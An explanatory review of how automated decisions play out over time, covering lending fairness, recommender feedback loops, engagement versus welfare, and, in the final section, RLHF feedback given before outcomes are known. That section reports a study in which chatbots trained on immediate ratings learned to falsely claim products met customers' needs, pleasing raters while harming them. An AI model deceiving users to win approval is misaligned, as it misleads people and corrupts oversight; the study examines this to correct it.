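Also in 2018, Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues modelled people who stop using a service that works badly for them. Suppose that each year a service makes errors for 10% of the users in group A and 40% of those in group B, everyone who experiences an error leaves, and 100 new people join from each group. Group A settles at 1,000 users and group B at 250. If the groups started at equal size, the average error rate falls from 25% to 16%, although the service has improved for nobody. Group A's share of users also rises from 50% to 80%, so a model retrained to reduce the average error will give even less weight to group B. Hashimoto and colleagues proposed training the model to minimize the worst error that any sufficiently large group might experience, which doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group.

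In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues simulated lending and other decisions over many rounds. According to *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026), these simulations showed that a one-step analysis can fail to predict long-run behaviour even with two groups and a fixed pool of applicants. In D'Amour and colleagues' lending simulation, equal opportunity harmed the disadvantaged group in the long run, while lending for profit alone did not. But in Palit and colleagues' simulator, where people's willingness to apply depended on past approvals and on their group's wealth, lending for profit alone left about as large a gap between the groups as equal opportunity did.

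### When a fairer policy costs less afterwards

Valdrighi and colleagues apply the logic of the two-round case to a whole population. They choose the best policy for each possible weight on fairness, using today's applicants. Then they let each policy change the applicants' scores and compare the policies again. A higher weight beats a lower one if it reduces either the lender's loss or the measured unfairness without increasing the other.

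Their Rawlsian measure, named after the philosopher John Rawls, looks only at the group with the greater burden. Raising the weight on it never lowers either group's acceptance rate, so what remains to check is the lender's loss. For a lender that counts profit, the later gain from accepting someone exactly at its break-even point is

$$c\,(\alpha^+ - \bar c)$$

where c is the loss on a default, c̄ the break-even chance of repaying, and α⁺ the chance after a repayment. With the numbers above, this is 4 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.4. It is positive whenever repaying raises the chance at all, and accepting a person at break-even costs nothing today. Some positive weight on fairness therefore pays for itself.

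The egalitarian measure is the difference between the groups' burdens. Under this measure, the lender's gain on the disadvantaged group must exceed what it loses by refusing good applicants in the other group. The disadvantaged group must also not overtake the other, because the gap would then open in the opposite direction.

The test used the 2003 credit scores from the Federal Reserve's report and assumed that a lender loses 5 on a default and gains 1 on a repaid loan. A default lowered the borrower's score by 150 points, and a refusal lowered it by 50. The table shows the Rawlsian results for three sizes of score gain from repayment. The last two columns, calculated from the score changes, give the chance of repaying above which a loan leaves the borrower with a higher expected score than a refusal.

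| Points gained by repaying | Every fairness weight below this is beaten | Cut-off for black applicants at that weight | Borrower's break-even if refusal costs nothing | Borrower's break-even if refusal costs 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The profit-maximising cut-off for black applicants was about 655, and the cut-off for white applicants didn't change. Under the egalitarian measure, the lender raised the white cut-off from about 600 to 700 as the weight on fairness approached 0.4. Because white applicants were the large majority, the lender's later loss was lowest when that weight was zero.

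"Better for both sides" here means only that the lender loses less and refuses a smaller share of the worse-off group. The 50-point penalty for refusal affects neither result, because refused applicants stay refused and the lender loses nothing on them. But the penalty largely determines whether the additional borrowers benefit. A borrower with a 0.6 chance of repaying gains from a loan in the middle row if refusal carries the 50-point penalty, but loses if there is no penalty.

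A lender that measures accuracy instead of profit can be misled further, because defaulting can make a borrower easier to predict, as in the earlier example. Valdrighi and colleagues tested this on the credit scores, assuming that repaying added nothing to a score and defaulting removed 150 points. As the weight on fairness rose, the average qualification of black applicants fell. The accuracy-based loss improved, but a profit-based loss with the same cut-offs did not. A team that tracked only accuracy and acceptance rates would conclude that the added weight on fairness had brought a net benefit.

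A fairness measure can also miss delayed harm. Suppose it counts only refusals of people who would have repaid, and being refused a loan lowers a person's credit score by more than defaulting does. Refusing more people can then improve the measure, because those refused become less qualified and no longer count as wrongly refused.

### Which assumptions decide between help and harm

These results are compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that fairness rules can lower a group's scores. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that lowering the lending cutoff slightly below the lender's break-even point is beneficial, while the harm in Liu and colleagues' model comes from lowering it so far that it passes the borrowers' own break-even point. In the lending example with three kinds of applicant, raising group A's lending rate from 20% to 50% helped the group, but raising it to 80% harmed it.

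Changing only the gain from repayment can reverse the result. When a repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score, lending to 80% of A lowers the group's mean score by 5.25 points. When it adds 150 points, the same loans raise the mean by 33 points, compared with 24 when the lender considers only profit. To predict whether parity will help, a lender therefore needs to know how much repaying a loan raises its own borrowers' scores.

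The effect of refusal matters in a similar way. Valdrighi and colleagues use a loss of 50 points for a refusal, well above the roughly 26 points at which parity began to do less damage than profit alone in that example. A loss that large is more plausible in the medical case they mention, where a patient refused treatment gets worse, than for a refused credit inquiry.

Group size matters in both models. Under parity, over-lending to the disadvantaged group costs the lender little if that group is small. Under the egalitarian measure, each additional refusal in the advantaged group counts for more in the total when that group is large.

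### Training on later outcomes

Several methods include the later outcome in the objective or the constraint. The tests described here are all at least partly simulated. Most start from real records, but the researchers wrote the rules for how people respond, and no test followed real applicants through repeated decisions.

ELF, the algorithm in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* that learns from an existing system's records, needs a later measurement for each person, such as their savings rate after two years. The user sets a minimum average for a group and a tolerated probability of error δ. ELF guarantees that

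$$\Pr(\text{the returned model falls short of the minimum}) \le \delta$$

ELF first trains a candidate model on part of the data. It then reweights the recorded outcomes in the rest to estimate what the candidate would have caused. If the old system approved half of one type of applicant and the candidate would approve 90%, each recorded approval counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times and each refusal 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times. ELF then calculates a confidence limit for the group's average outcome and returns the candidate only if it passes. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

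The researchers tested ELF on data about young people in US foster care, with employment as the outcome to predict and an invented delayed impact. With δ at 10%, none of the models that ELF returned in 500 trials broke the constraints, while methods that enforced static criteria always broke the constraint for black youth. ELF returned no model with fewer than 1,000 records, and with 4,096 it returned one 91% of the time. The invented impact always rose when the model made a favourable prediction, so the test didn't include favourable decisions that cause harm, such as a loan that harms its borrower. The guarantee also depends on the world not having changed since the data were collected, and that assumption is harder to defend the longer the harm takes to appear.

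ELF handles delay but not repetition, since it evaluates one decision per person. Lear and Zhang use reinforcement learning to evaluate a whole sequence of decisions. They add up each person's expected gains in qualification over all rounds and penalise the squared difference between the groups' averages. They also divide this difference into a direct effect of decisions, a delayed effect through later states, and a part due only to the environment. Equal average gains meet this criterion but don't close an existing gap. If one group starts 100 points behind and both gain 50, it is still 100 points behind.

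Palit and colleagues compared objectives in a simulated lending market with 12,000 men and 12,000 women, using starting data from a US income survey. Their main learner takes into account how its policy changes who applies. The results after 3,000 episodes of deployment were:

| Objective added to profit | Lender's profit (millions) | Wealth gap | Men's wealth gain divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
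| None | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Smaller gap in approval of creditworthy applicants | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Smaller gap in wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |
| More wealth for the poorer group | 1.27 | 3,082 | 0.10 |

The lender met the approval constraint easily early on. The penalty then faded, and the lender behaved much as it did when it pursued only profit. Men started wealthier and applied more, eventually filing four times as many applications as women. The share of women who received a loan in an episode peaked at around 5–7% and then fell to 1.8%, while approval rates stayed nearly equal for the men and women who still applied.

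Palit and colleagues conclude that long-run fairness needs a constraint on outcomes. Their last row shows that this isn't sufficient, because rewarding the poorer group's wealth produced a larger gap in the opposite direction. Their model also can't show the harm that Liu and colleagues found, because a default leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged. More lending therefore never makes anyone poorer in the model, which favours objectives that lead to more loans.

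### Outcomes seen only for accepted people

Most of these methods need to know who would have repaid, but a lender finds this out only for people who got a loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that measuring fairness on accepted applicants alone doesn't work. For equal opportunity, the measured gap is always zero because all the applicants being compared were accepted.

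A lender can instead predict the missing outcomes, but the errors then depend on how many people it refuses. If r is a group's refusal rate and ε the average prediction error among those refused, the measured gap in the ability to repay is

$$\tilde\Delta = \Delta + r_A\varepsilon_A - r_B\varepsilon_B$$

Suppose the model underestimates refused applicants by 10 percentage points in both groups, and the lender refuses 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The measured gap between the groups is then wrong by 6 points, even though the model's error for refused applicants is the same in each.

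Valdrighi and colleagues train the lender to accept some uncertain applicants so that it keeps learning about people like those it refuses. In a simulated lending market, a learner that maximised profit had an equal-opportunity gap of 0.38. Their algorithm, SELLF, kept the gap at or below 0.05, about as low as a comparison algorithm that had access to every outcome, but reduced the reward by about 23%. In a simulation of school admissions, no algorithm got the gap down to 0.05. The exploratory loans help the lender measure fairness better, but they can also do harm, because some recipients default and lose credit-score points.

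### The price of fairness in one round and in many

*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026) defines fairness as a limit on the difference between the groups' mean scores after the lender has acted. The price of fairness is the largest share of profit that the lender can lose by meeting this limit. In a single round, that share can approach 100%, even when the groups start almost identical.

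Equalizing two groups' mean scores can cost a lender most of its profit. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and everyone in A scores 10 points more than everyone in B. Borrowers in A have a 0.9 chance of repaying, against 0.79 in B. A loan raises a borrower's score by an average of 52.5 points in A and about 28 in B. To make the means equal after one round, the lender has to lend to everyone in B and only 34% of A, and it loses 76% of its profit.

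Jabbari and Wang propose lending, over many rounds, to everyone whose score a loan would raise on average, including people on whom the lender loses money at first. Scores have a maximum, so both groups move towards it, and the early losses become small compared with later profits. Jabbari and Wang prove that the price can then fall close to zero, but only under strict conditions. When scores change after every loan, the chance of failure must be very small for everyone selected. With scores up to 100 and a 10-point lead for A, a typical limit on that chance would be 1%, which excludes the applicant with a 0.79 chance. In another version of the proof, the lender observes many loans before a score changes. As written, this version also assumes that a loan raises every applicant's expected score. Both versions leave out people whom loans would harm, and allow whatever gap these people cause.

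Their simulation was less restrictive and still favoured the investment policy. Over 100 rounds with a million artificial applicants, the policy narrowed the gap and earned more in total than a myopic lender or two lenders that limited the gap at each step. Jabbari and Wang note that the lender must be able to absorb the initial losses. A lender that judges each year by that year's profit would stop before the investment paid off.

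## How recommender systems change their users and their own data over time

Recommender systems, the software that picks which few items each user of a site sees, don't record how users would have responded to the items left out, just as a lender doesn't find out whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. They also make far more decisions per person than a lender does. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a Chinese short-video platform whose feed offers the average user about 400 videos a day. At that pace, it can take only weeks for recommendations to change what people watch and for the changed viewing to alter the recommendations.

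### One turn of the loop

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe the cycle that most recommender systems follow. Step by step, it runs like this:

1. A model predicts how likely a user is to click on, watch or buy each item.
2. The system ranks the items by this prediction.
3. It shows the user the items at the top of the ranking.
4. It records how the user responds.
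5. The company retrains the model on the recorded responses, and the cycle starts again.

A common method of prediction gives every user u and every item i a short list of numbers, p_u and q_i, and computes the score

$$s(u,i) = p_u^\top q_i$$

by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the entries stood for comedy and horror, a user with (0.9, 0.1) would score 0.9 for a pure comedy and 0.1 for a pure horror film. In practice the model learns the numbers from past responses, and nobody decides in advance what they stand for.

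The score concerns the user's response to the item on the screen, so the objective is usually close to myopic. De Pasquale and colleagues note that researchers have tried to optimise for later outcomes such as satisfaction or retention, but that sparse data and delayed feedback make this difficult. They describe reinforcement-learning recommenders as still largely experimental.

Ranking can distort the outcome even when every prediction is right. If one video has a 5.1% chance of a click and another has 5.0%, and the feed has room for only one, the first gets all the views. A new creator whose videos always come a close second gets no audience. De Pasquale and colleagues add that creators move towards formats that attract strong engagement, such as emotionally charged or sensational posts. What the system promotes this year therefore partly determines which items are available next year,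 but the score for a single click doesn't include this effect.

### Items that nobody sees

Suppose a recommender shows a user a video only if it predicts at least a 5% chance that she will watch it. She would watch 12% of the gardening videos she was shown, but the system predicts 4%, so it never shows her one and never collects the data that would correct its estimate. If it instead predicts 12% and the true rate is 4%, it shows her the videos, records that she skips nearly all of them, and lowers its estimate. The errors that last are therefore mostly underestimates of users' interests.

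Showing her 100 gardening videos would reveal the mistake. The model's estimates imply that she would watch four of them and five of the videos they replace, so the expected loss is one view. If she actually watches 12% of gardening videos, the system gains seven views for every 100 it shows her in place of the others from then on. A myopic objective counts the expected loss but gives no weight to what the system would learn, so the system never runs the trial.

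The same problem can build up across a group of users. De Pasquale and colleagues describe how people for whom a model predicts poorly receive less relevant recommendations and engage less. The system then has fewer responses it can use to improve its predictions for them.

### Tastes that change

When a user clicks more and more on one kind of item, the system may have discovered a taste or created one. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, model the second possibility. A person's tastes p and an item q are both arrows of length 1, and the person's rating of the item is p^⊤q, which lies between −1 and 1. After each viewing, tastes move according to

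$$p_{t+1} \propto p_t + \eta\,(p_t^\top q)\,q$$

where η sets how easily they move, and the result is rescaled to length 1. People drift towards items they like and away from items they dislike, and the drift is faster when the feeling is stronger.

Take η = 0.1 and an item that the person likes only slightly, with a rating of 0.2. If the system keeps showing it, the formula gives:

| Times shown | Rating of the item | Similarity to the person's original tastes |
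|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.46 |

The platform's records would show growing enthusiasm, but they could look much the same if the person had always loved such items and the model had been slow to detect this. To tell these explanations apart, the company would need a randomly chosen group that hadn't seen the item. If that group gives it 0.2 on first viewing while the exposed group gives it 0.96, the exposure caused the difference.

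In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a platform can push a user's rating towards the maximum by repeatedly recommending any item that the user likes even slightly. A platform that maximises ratings therefore has no reason to check how far the user's tastes have moved. Dean and Morgenstern call rating maximisation almost trivial in this model, and also study limiting the change in tastes as a separate objective. They construct a mixture of recommendations that keeps a person's tastes roughly where they began, provided that the stock of items is varied enough and the system knows or can infer the person's initial tastes.

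The model leaves out boredom, which Dean and Morgenstern mention as an opposing effect. A change in taste isn't always harmful, and many people are glad to have acquired a taste for jazz, but the rating objective would score an acquired taste for gambling videos just as highly.

### Users who leave

Users who leave disappear from the averages, as in the earlier example of a service that made more errors for one group. Suppose 500 users click ten times a day and another 500 click twice, for an average of six. A redesign drives away half of the light users but doesn't change how often the remaining users click. The average among those who remain rises to 7.3, while total clicks fall from 6,000 a day to 5,500.

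A company can avoid this mistake by dividing by the number of users at the start, which gives 5.5 clicks instead of 7.3. Luo and colleagues did this in their experiment by sampling 200,000 users who were active on the first day and counting all of them on every later day of the campaign, whether or not they came back. This method still misses people who would have joined if the service had been better.

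### More clicks and less benefit

So far, this section has assumed that a click is good for the user when it happens. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, drop this assumption. In their model, a person sometimes acts on impulse and sometimes on considered judgement, and the two can conflict over whether to keep watching. The platform in the model wants only to make its users happy but can observe only their engagement.

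A simplified version with numbers shows how engagement and welfare come apart. Suppose the first four videos in a session are worth 0.5 each to a user, after subtracting the value of her time. Every later video is worth −0.5, because by then she would rather be asleep. Her considered choice would be to stop after four. But after the fourth video, and after each one that follows, an impulse makes her watch another with probability p. She then watches p/(1 − p) extra videos on average, and the session is worth

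$$2 - 0.5\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

to her. She decides whether to open the app in a calm moment, and does so only if the session is worth more than zero.

| Strength of the impulse, p | Videos per session | Value to the user | Does she open the app? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | +1.5 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 7 | +0.5 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 13 if she opened it | −2.5 | No |

As a platform makes its videos harder to put down, raising p, a user's sessions get longer until p reaches 0.8, when she quits altogether. In their fuller model, Kleinberg and colleagues show that long sessions can bring people very little, and that changes can keep raising engagement until users suddenly leave.

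More engagement can also be good for the user. If the platform instead offers six worthwhile videos and leaves p at 0.5, she again watches seven per session, but the session is now worth +2.5 rather than +0.5. A platform that only counts videos can't tell these two cases apart.

The user in this example knows what a session is worth. If real people need months to learn that, a two-week test of the stickiest version would show 13 videos per session and no users leaving.

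One response is to estimate the user's benefit before recommending anything. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose this for systems that suggest places to visit. With V for the enjoyment of a visit, C for the cost of the trip and ε for whatever the system can't predict, it recommends a place only if

$$\Pr(V - C + \varepsilon \ge 0) \ge \alpha$$

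and otherwise stays silent or suggests something safer. A second test limits expected regret, the gap between the recommended place and the best one available. A restaurant across town with an enjoyment of 10 and a travel cost of 6 passes the first test easily. It still leaves the visitor worse off than a café next door with an enjoyment of 6 and a cost of 1. Travel costs are fairly easy to estimate. The operator of a video feed would have to estimate the cost of lost sleep, which its records don't contain.

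### Simulating years of the loop

Companies rarely let outsiders follow this loop for years, so most researchers simulate it. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) starts from the real Amazon purchases of 2,191 US consumers in 1,561 product categories. It fits the recommender and a model of how people choose on their own to the first six months of data, then simulates two years of shopping day by day.

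On each simulated day, customers bought as many items as their real counterparts had. For every purchase, a customer picked from the recommender's list of 20 items with a fixed probability, the adoption rate. Otherwise the customer chose from a mixture of bestsellers, earlier purchases and unfamiliar products. The recommender retrained every month. The simulations covered six recommendation algorithms and a bestseller list, with adoption rates from 0 to 100%.

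They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over products and approaches 1 when nearly all of them go to one product. The individual coefficient describes one customer's purchases, and the collective coefficient describes everyone's purchases together. The table compares full adoption with none for the two algorithms that differed most:

| Algorithm | Individual concentration | Collective concentration | Overlap between customers' purchases |
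|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | −11% | +28% | +110% |
| NeuMF | −35% | About the same | −33% |

With most of the algorithms, each person's purchases became more varied while total demand concentrated on fewer products. For example, suppose four customers each buy four units of a different favourite, so each product has a quarter of all sales. A recommender then leads each customer to replace two of those units with the same fifth product. Every customer now buys two products instead of one, but the fifth product has half of all sales.

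The size of the effect depends on the algorithm. LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular products, while NeuMF made the most accurate predictions and left collective concentration roughly unchanged. The tenth of customers who bought the least hardly changed under either algorithm. Barlacchi and colleagues suggest that the models have too little data on these customers to influence them.

The individual results are limited because the measure covers only products that the customer has bought at least once. It therefore measures how evenly purchases are spread, not how many different products the customer buys. Someone who buys coffee five times and tea five times has a coefficient of 0. Someone who buys coffee five times and five other products once each has a coefficient of 0.33, and so counts as less varied.

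In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) then repeated the exercise with eight algorithms, 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music service Last.fm. On the Amazon data, full adoption of the SpectralCF algorithm raised collective concentration from 0.71 to 0.95. On the Last.fm data, collective concentration changed little. As adoption rose, individual users spread their listening much more evenly, but with SpectralCF they did this by redistributing their attention among music they already played.

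The 2026 paper also qualifies the earlier finding about individuals. With every algorithm and at any fixed adoption rate, each person's purchases and listening became steadily less evenly spread over the two simulated years. The researchers conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is illusory, because it appears only in comparisons between different adoption rates.

That conclusion goes further than the simulation supports. The decline appeared at every adoption rate tested, including zero, where nobody follows the recommender. Some of the decline may come from the measure itself. A customer whose first three purchases are all different starts with a coefficient of 0, which can only rise as later purchases repeat earlier ones. The recommender's effect within the simulation is the difference between high and low adoption on the same date. By that comparison, individuals' purchases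 were usually more even with the recommender than without it.

Simulations like these show that a mechanism can produce an effect, but the result depends on how the researchers assume people choose. Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge that their shoppers ignore prices, brand loyalty and the appeal of novelty. The shoppers also can't leave, buy more or regret a purchase, because each copies a real person's level of activity. The simulations therefore can't show users quitting or becoming worse off. Even the case without a recommender is influenced by recommendations, because the simulation starts from real purchases made when Amazon was already recommending products.

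Field evidence on this question is mixed. Barlacchi and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and Hosanagar at an online retailer that matches their own 2025 result, in which recommendations increased variety for individuals but reduced it across the market. They also cite work on Spotify in which recommendations narrowed what individuals listened to.

### A sleep reminder that raised late-night viewing

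Luo and colleagues used data from a randomised experiment on a live platform, which the simulations lack. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform ran a campaign against late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. If one of these users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the system raised the ranking score of the reminder videos until the user had been shown one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 who were not assigned to the campaign.

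The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect:

| Outcome in the campaign week | Change among everyone assigned | Estimated change among those the boost reached |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +92.85% |
| Total use of the app | +2.18% | +13.51% |
| Time spent on short videos | +2.71% | +16.77% |
| Time spent on live streams | No significant change | No significant change |

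The figures in the right-hand column are much larger because only 18.5% of the assigned users and 2.3% of the others saw a reminder. If the whole effect came from the extra 16.2%, it must have been about six times as large among them. Relative to these users' own habits, the increase was probably smaller than 93%, because Luo and colleagues divide it by the night use of unexposed users in general. The people the boost reached were by definition on the app at night, so they probably used it more at those hours to begin with.

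Weekly late-night use was 13.8% higher during the campaign and still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after it ended. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to the problem of unseen items. They say the system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos and related material, and had shown them too few to correct the estimate. The reminders forced the system to test this interest, and it learned from how users responded. It then filled their feeds with videos that suited them better, so they watched more.

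Several findings support this account. The mix of videos in people's feeds changed across many categories, and categories popular with fans of celebrity videos tended to gain the most. The share of game videos rose by about 4% from its previous level and stayed there for the next eight weeks, while the share of book videos fell by 2.4%. There was no change in live streams, which a separate system selects, or among assigned users who never opened the app at night.

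Other findings fit this account less well. The share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 1.5% in the campaign week and 0.6% afterwards, much less than that of games. The account also predicts that celebrity recommendations would change most for people who had previously received a moderate number of them. The estimates follow this pattern, but the differences between groups aren't statistically significant. Staying up late may also have shifted the mix directly, if people watch different things at night. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out that the celebrities made people feel more attached to the platform as a whole.

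Whatever the mechanism, the experiment shows how a narrow evaluation can mislead. A team that counted only how many users received a reminder would have called the campaign a success. Comparing assigned users with unassigned ones may still understate the effect, because the platform trains on everyone's data together and may have slightly changed the unassigned users' feeds too.

Luo and colleagues measured engagement and leave welfare as an open question, so the experiment doesn't show that users were worse off. Some people may have enjoyed a better feed and others may have lost sleep they needed, and both would have raised the engagement figures in the table.

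### Fewer ads and fewer notifications

Two large companies have reported experiments whose early results pointed the wrong way. At Google, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied how people's response to search ads changes with experience in *Focusing on the Long-term*. In a companion article, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), they call a decrease in people's tendency to interact with ads "ads blindness" and an increase "sightedness".

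An experiment can isolate what users learn from the ads they see by showing two groups different numbers of ads for some months and then showing both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in how often the groups click comes from what they learned earlier.

This learning can turn an initial gain into a loss. Suppose a company shows 20% more ads but earns only 12% more at first because the added ads are less relevant. If people gradually start clicking 15% less often on all ads, revenue ends at 1.12 × 0.85 = 0.952 of its original level, a loss of about 5%. A two-week test would show most of the initial gain but end before most of the drop in clicks.

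Hohnhold and colleagues found that the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked drives both ad blindness and ad sightedness. They built a model that predicts the long-term effect from short-term measurements, and Google used the findings to halve the number of ads on its mobile search pages. *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the study, explains that showing fewer ads earns less in the short term but more in the long term.

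Facebook's data scientists reported a similar result for notifications. Sending people only a few, highly relevant notifications made them more satisfied but at first seemed to reduce their use of Facebook. The team suspected that the drop was temporary and continued the experiment for a year. Usage gradually recovered, and after a year the people who received fewer notifications were using Facebook more than those who received the usual number.

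| Change | Early effect | Late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep reminders | Late-night use up 13.8% in the first week | Up 3.6% in the eighth week after the campaign |
| Fewer search ads | Less revenue | More revenue |
| Fewer notifications | Less use of Facebook | More use of Facebook |

The early effect shrank in the first case and changed sign in the other two, so no simple rule converts an early result into a late one. Large platforms can measure late effects directly. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes how Facebook's testing system keeps a holdout group that receives none of the changes under test, which lets the company measure their cumulative effect over years.

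The ad and notification results are encouraging, but both come from the companies themselves, which have little reason to publish tests in which annoying their users increased profit. Both also concern harms that eventually cost the company revenue or usage, as users ignore ads or abandon apps, whereas users' lost sleep may never do so.

### Evidence against a simple story of harm

Personalised ranking can also help people find what they want. Uğurel and Yabe report that Donnelly and colleagues used a large field experiment to estimate how much consumers gain from personalised rankings compared with a single list of bestsellers. The gains were substantial, but some consumers benefited much more than others.

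This is stronger evidence than a rise in clicks because the comparison estimates the value of what people bought, not just how much attention they gave. But such estimates infer the benefit from people's choices, so they are more convincing for a shop, where customers compare products and pay for them, than for a feed late at night, where impulse and considered judgement are more likely to conflict.

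The evidence that recommenders steadily push people's opinions apart is weaker. Barlacchi and colleagues cite large-scale experiments, published by Guess and colleagues in 2023, that found no short-term effect on political attitudes from filter bubbles, which are feeds that mostly repeat what their users already believe. Barlacchi and colleagues also cite an audit of YouTube that documented chains of recommendations leading to more extreme content. Both findings can be true because a system can offer extreme material without changing the views of most people who see it.

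Leaving a platform has somewhat larger effects. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) randomly chose people to deactivate their Facebook accounts. Newport summarises the results in *Top Economists Study What Happens When You Stop Using Facebook*. Those who left became less polarised on policy, but their dislike of the other political party didn't fall significantly. They reported being happier and less anxious. They also spent 15% less time reading news online and correctly answered fewer questions about recent events.

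The deactivation experiment tests Facebook as a whole, including friends' posts, ads and arguments, so it can't isolate the effect of the ranking. It also took only a small number of people off Facebook while everyone around them kept using it. If recommendations change what creators produce or what a group of friends talks about, this affects both the people who leave for a few weeks and the people who stay, so comparing the two groups can miss that effect.

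## Ratings of AI assistants given before the consequences are known

An AI assistant often learns from a single judgement that someone makes before acting on its advice, whereas a recommender system at least records whether its users come back.

Companies train assistants partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two responses to the same request and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give each response a score r that reproduces the raters' choices through the formula

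$$\Pr(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

so that a response scoring one point more than another wins about 73% of the time. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to produce responses with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behaviour.

If someone asks an assistant whether to repair or sell an old car, the rater judges the answer before the person has done either. Later consequences affect the reward only through the rater's guess about them. This guess works like bootstrapping, since it stands in for rewards that nobody observed, but the rater bases much of it on the answer being judged. An assistant can therefore raise its reward by giving better advice or by making bad advice sound promising.

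### Foresight and hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, separate what a user expects from advice from what the advice is likely to bring. Let z be the user's state of mind after the conversation and s the true state of the world, such as which features a television has. EU(s, z) is the utility to expect over the next N steps if the user acts on z in world s. The two values are

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\,EU(s,z), \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\,EU(s,z)$$

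where b is the user's belief about the world and P^W is the belief of a separate simulator. In both formulas the user acts on what the assistant said. In the first, the assistant's words also affect how well those actions seem likely to turn out, so a false promise raises the value directly.

Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, changes when the rating takes place:

1. A real or simulated user talks to the assistant.
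2. The user makes a decision, such as buying a television.
3. A language model simulates the outcome.
4. An evaluator sees the outcome and then gives feedback.
5. The assistant trains on this feedback as in ordinary RLHF.

The assistant still trains on one conversation at a time, and only the evaluator looks further ahead.

Liang and colleagues prove that N steps of accurate hindsight are enough to estimate the difference in utility between two assistants to within γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ), if each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, this margin is 99 for ordinary RLHF, which uses no hindsight (N = 0), and about 1 with 458 steps of hindsight.

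### A television without 8K

In the main test, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three products. The chatbot can see a table of their features and prices, but the customer has to ask. Each customer has one requirement, such as 8K resolution, and some also want the lowest price. The true utility is:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement
- the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, if it does

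In one case, two televisions met the requirement, at $1,475 and $1,807. Buying the cheaper one scores 1, and buying the other scores 1,475/1,807, or 0.82.

In another case, the customer needed 8K resolution, and none of the three televisions had it. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that options A and C did, while one trained with hindsight said that none did. Suppose the customer believes the false claim and buys C. The ratings below are illustrative because Liang and colleagues report averages, not ratings for single conversations.

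| Chatbot's answer | Customer's decision | Rating at once | Rating after the outcome | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C have 8K (false) | Buys C | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| None has 8K (true) | Buys nothing | 3 | 3 | 0 |

An evaluator who compares the two conversations before learning what arrived in the box prefers the false answer, and training on that preference makes such answers more likely. The evaluator would prefer the true answer after learning what arrived.

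Liang and colleagues trained Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 comparisons from simulated customers. They used PPO, the algorithm from the robot experiments, and DPO, which learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons without a reward model. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. With hindsight, both rose. At the end of training the averages were:

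| Training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight | 0.35 | +0.18 |

Since no outcome scores below −1, an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable, although nearly all were delighted with the service. Results for restaurant recommendations and course advice moved in the same directions.

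They then tested finished chatbots with 200 people, half of whom used each version. This study used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trained with DPO. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
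| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers who would return the product) | 64% | 23% |

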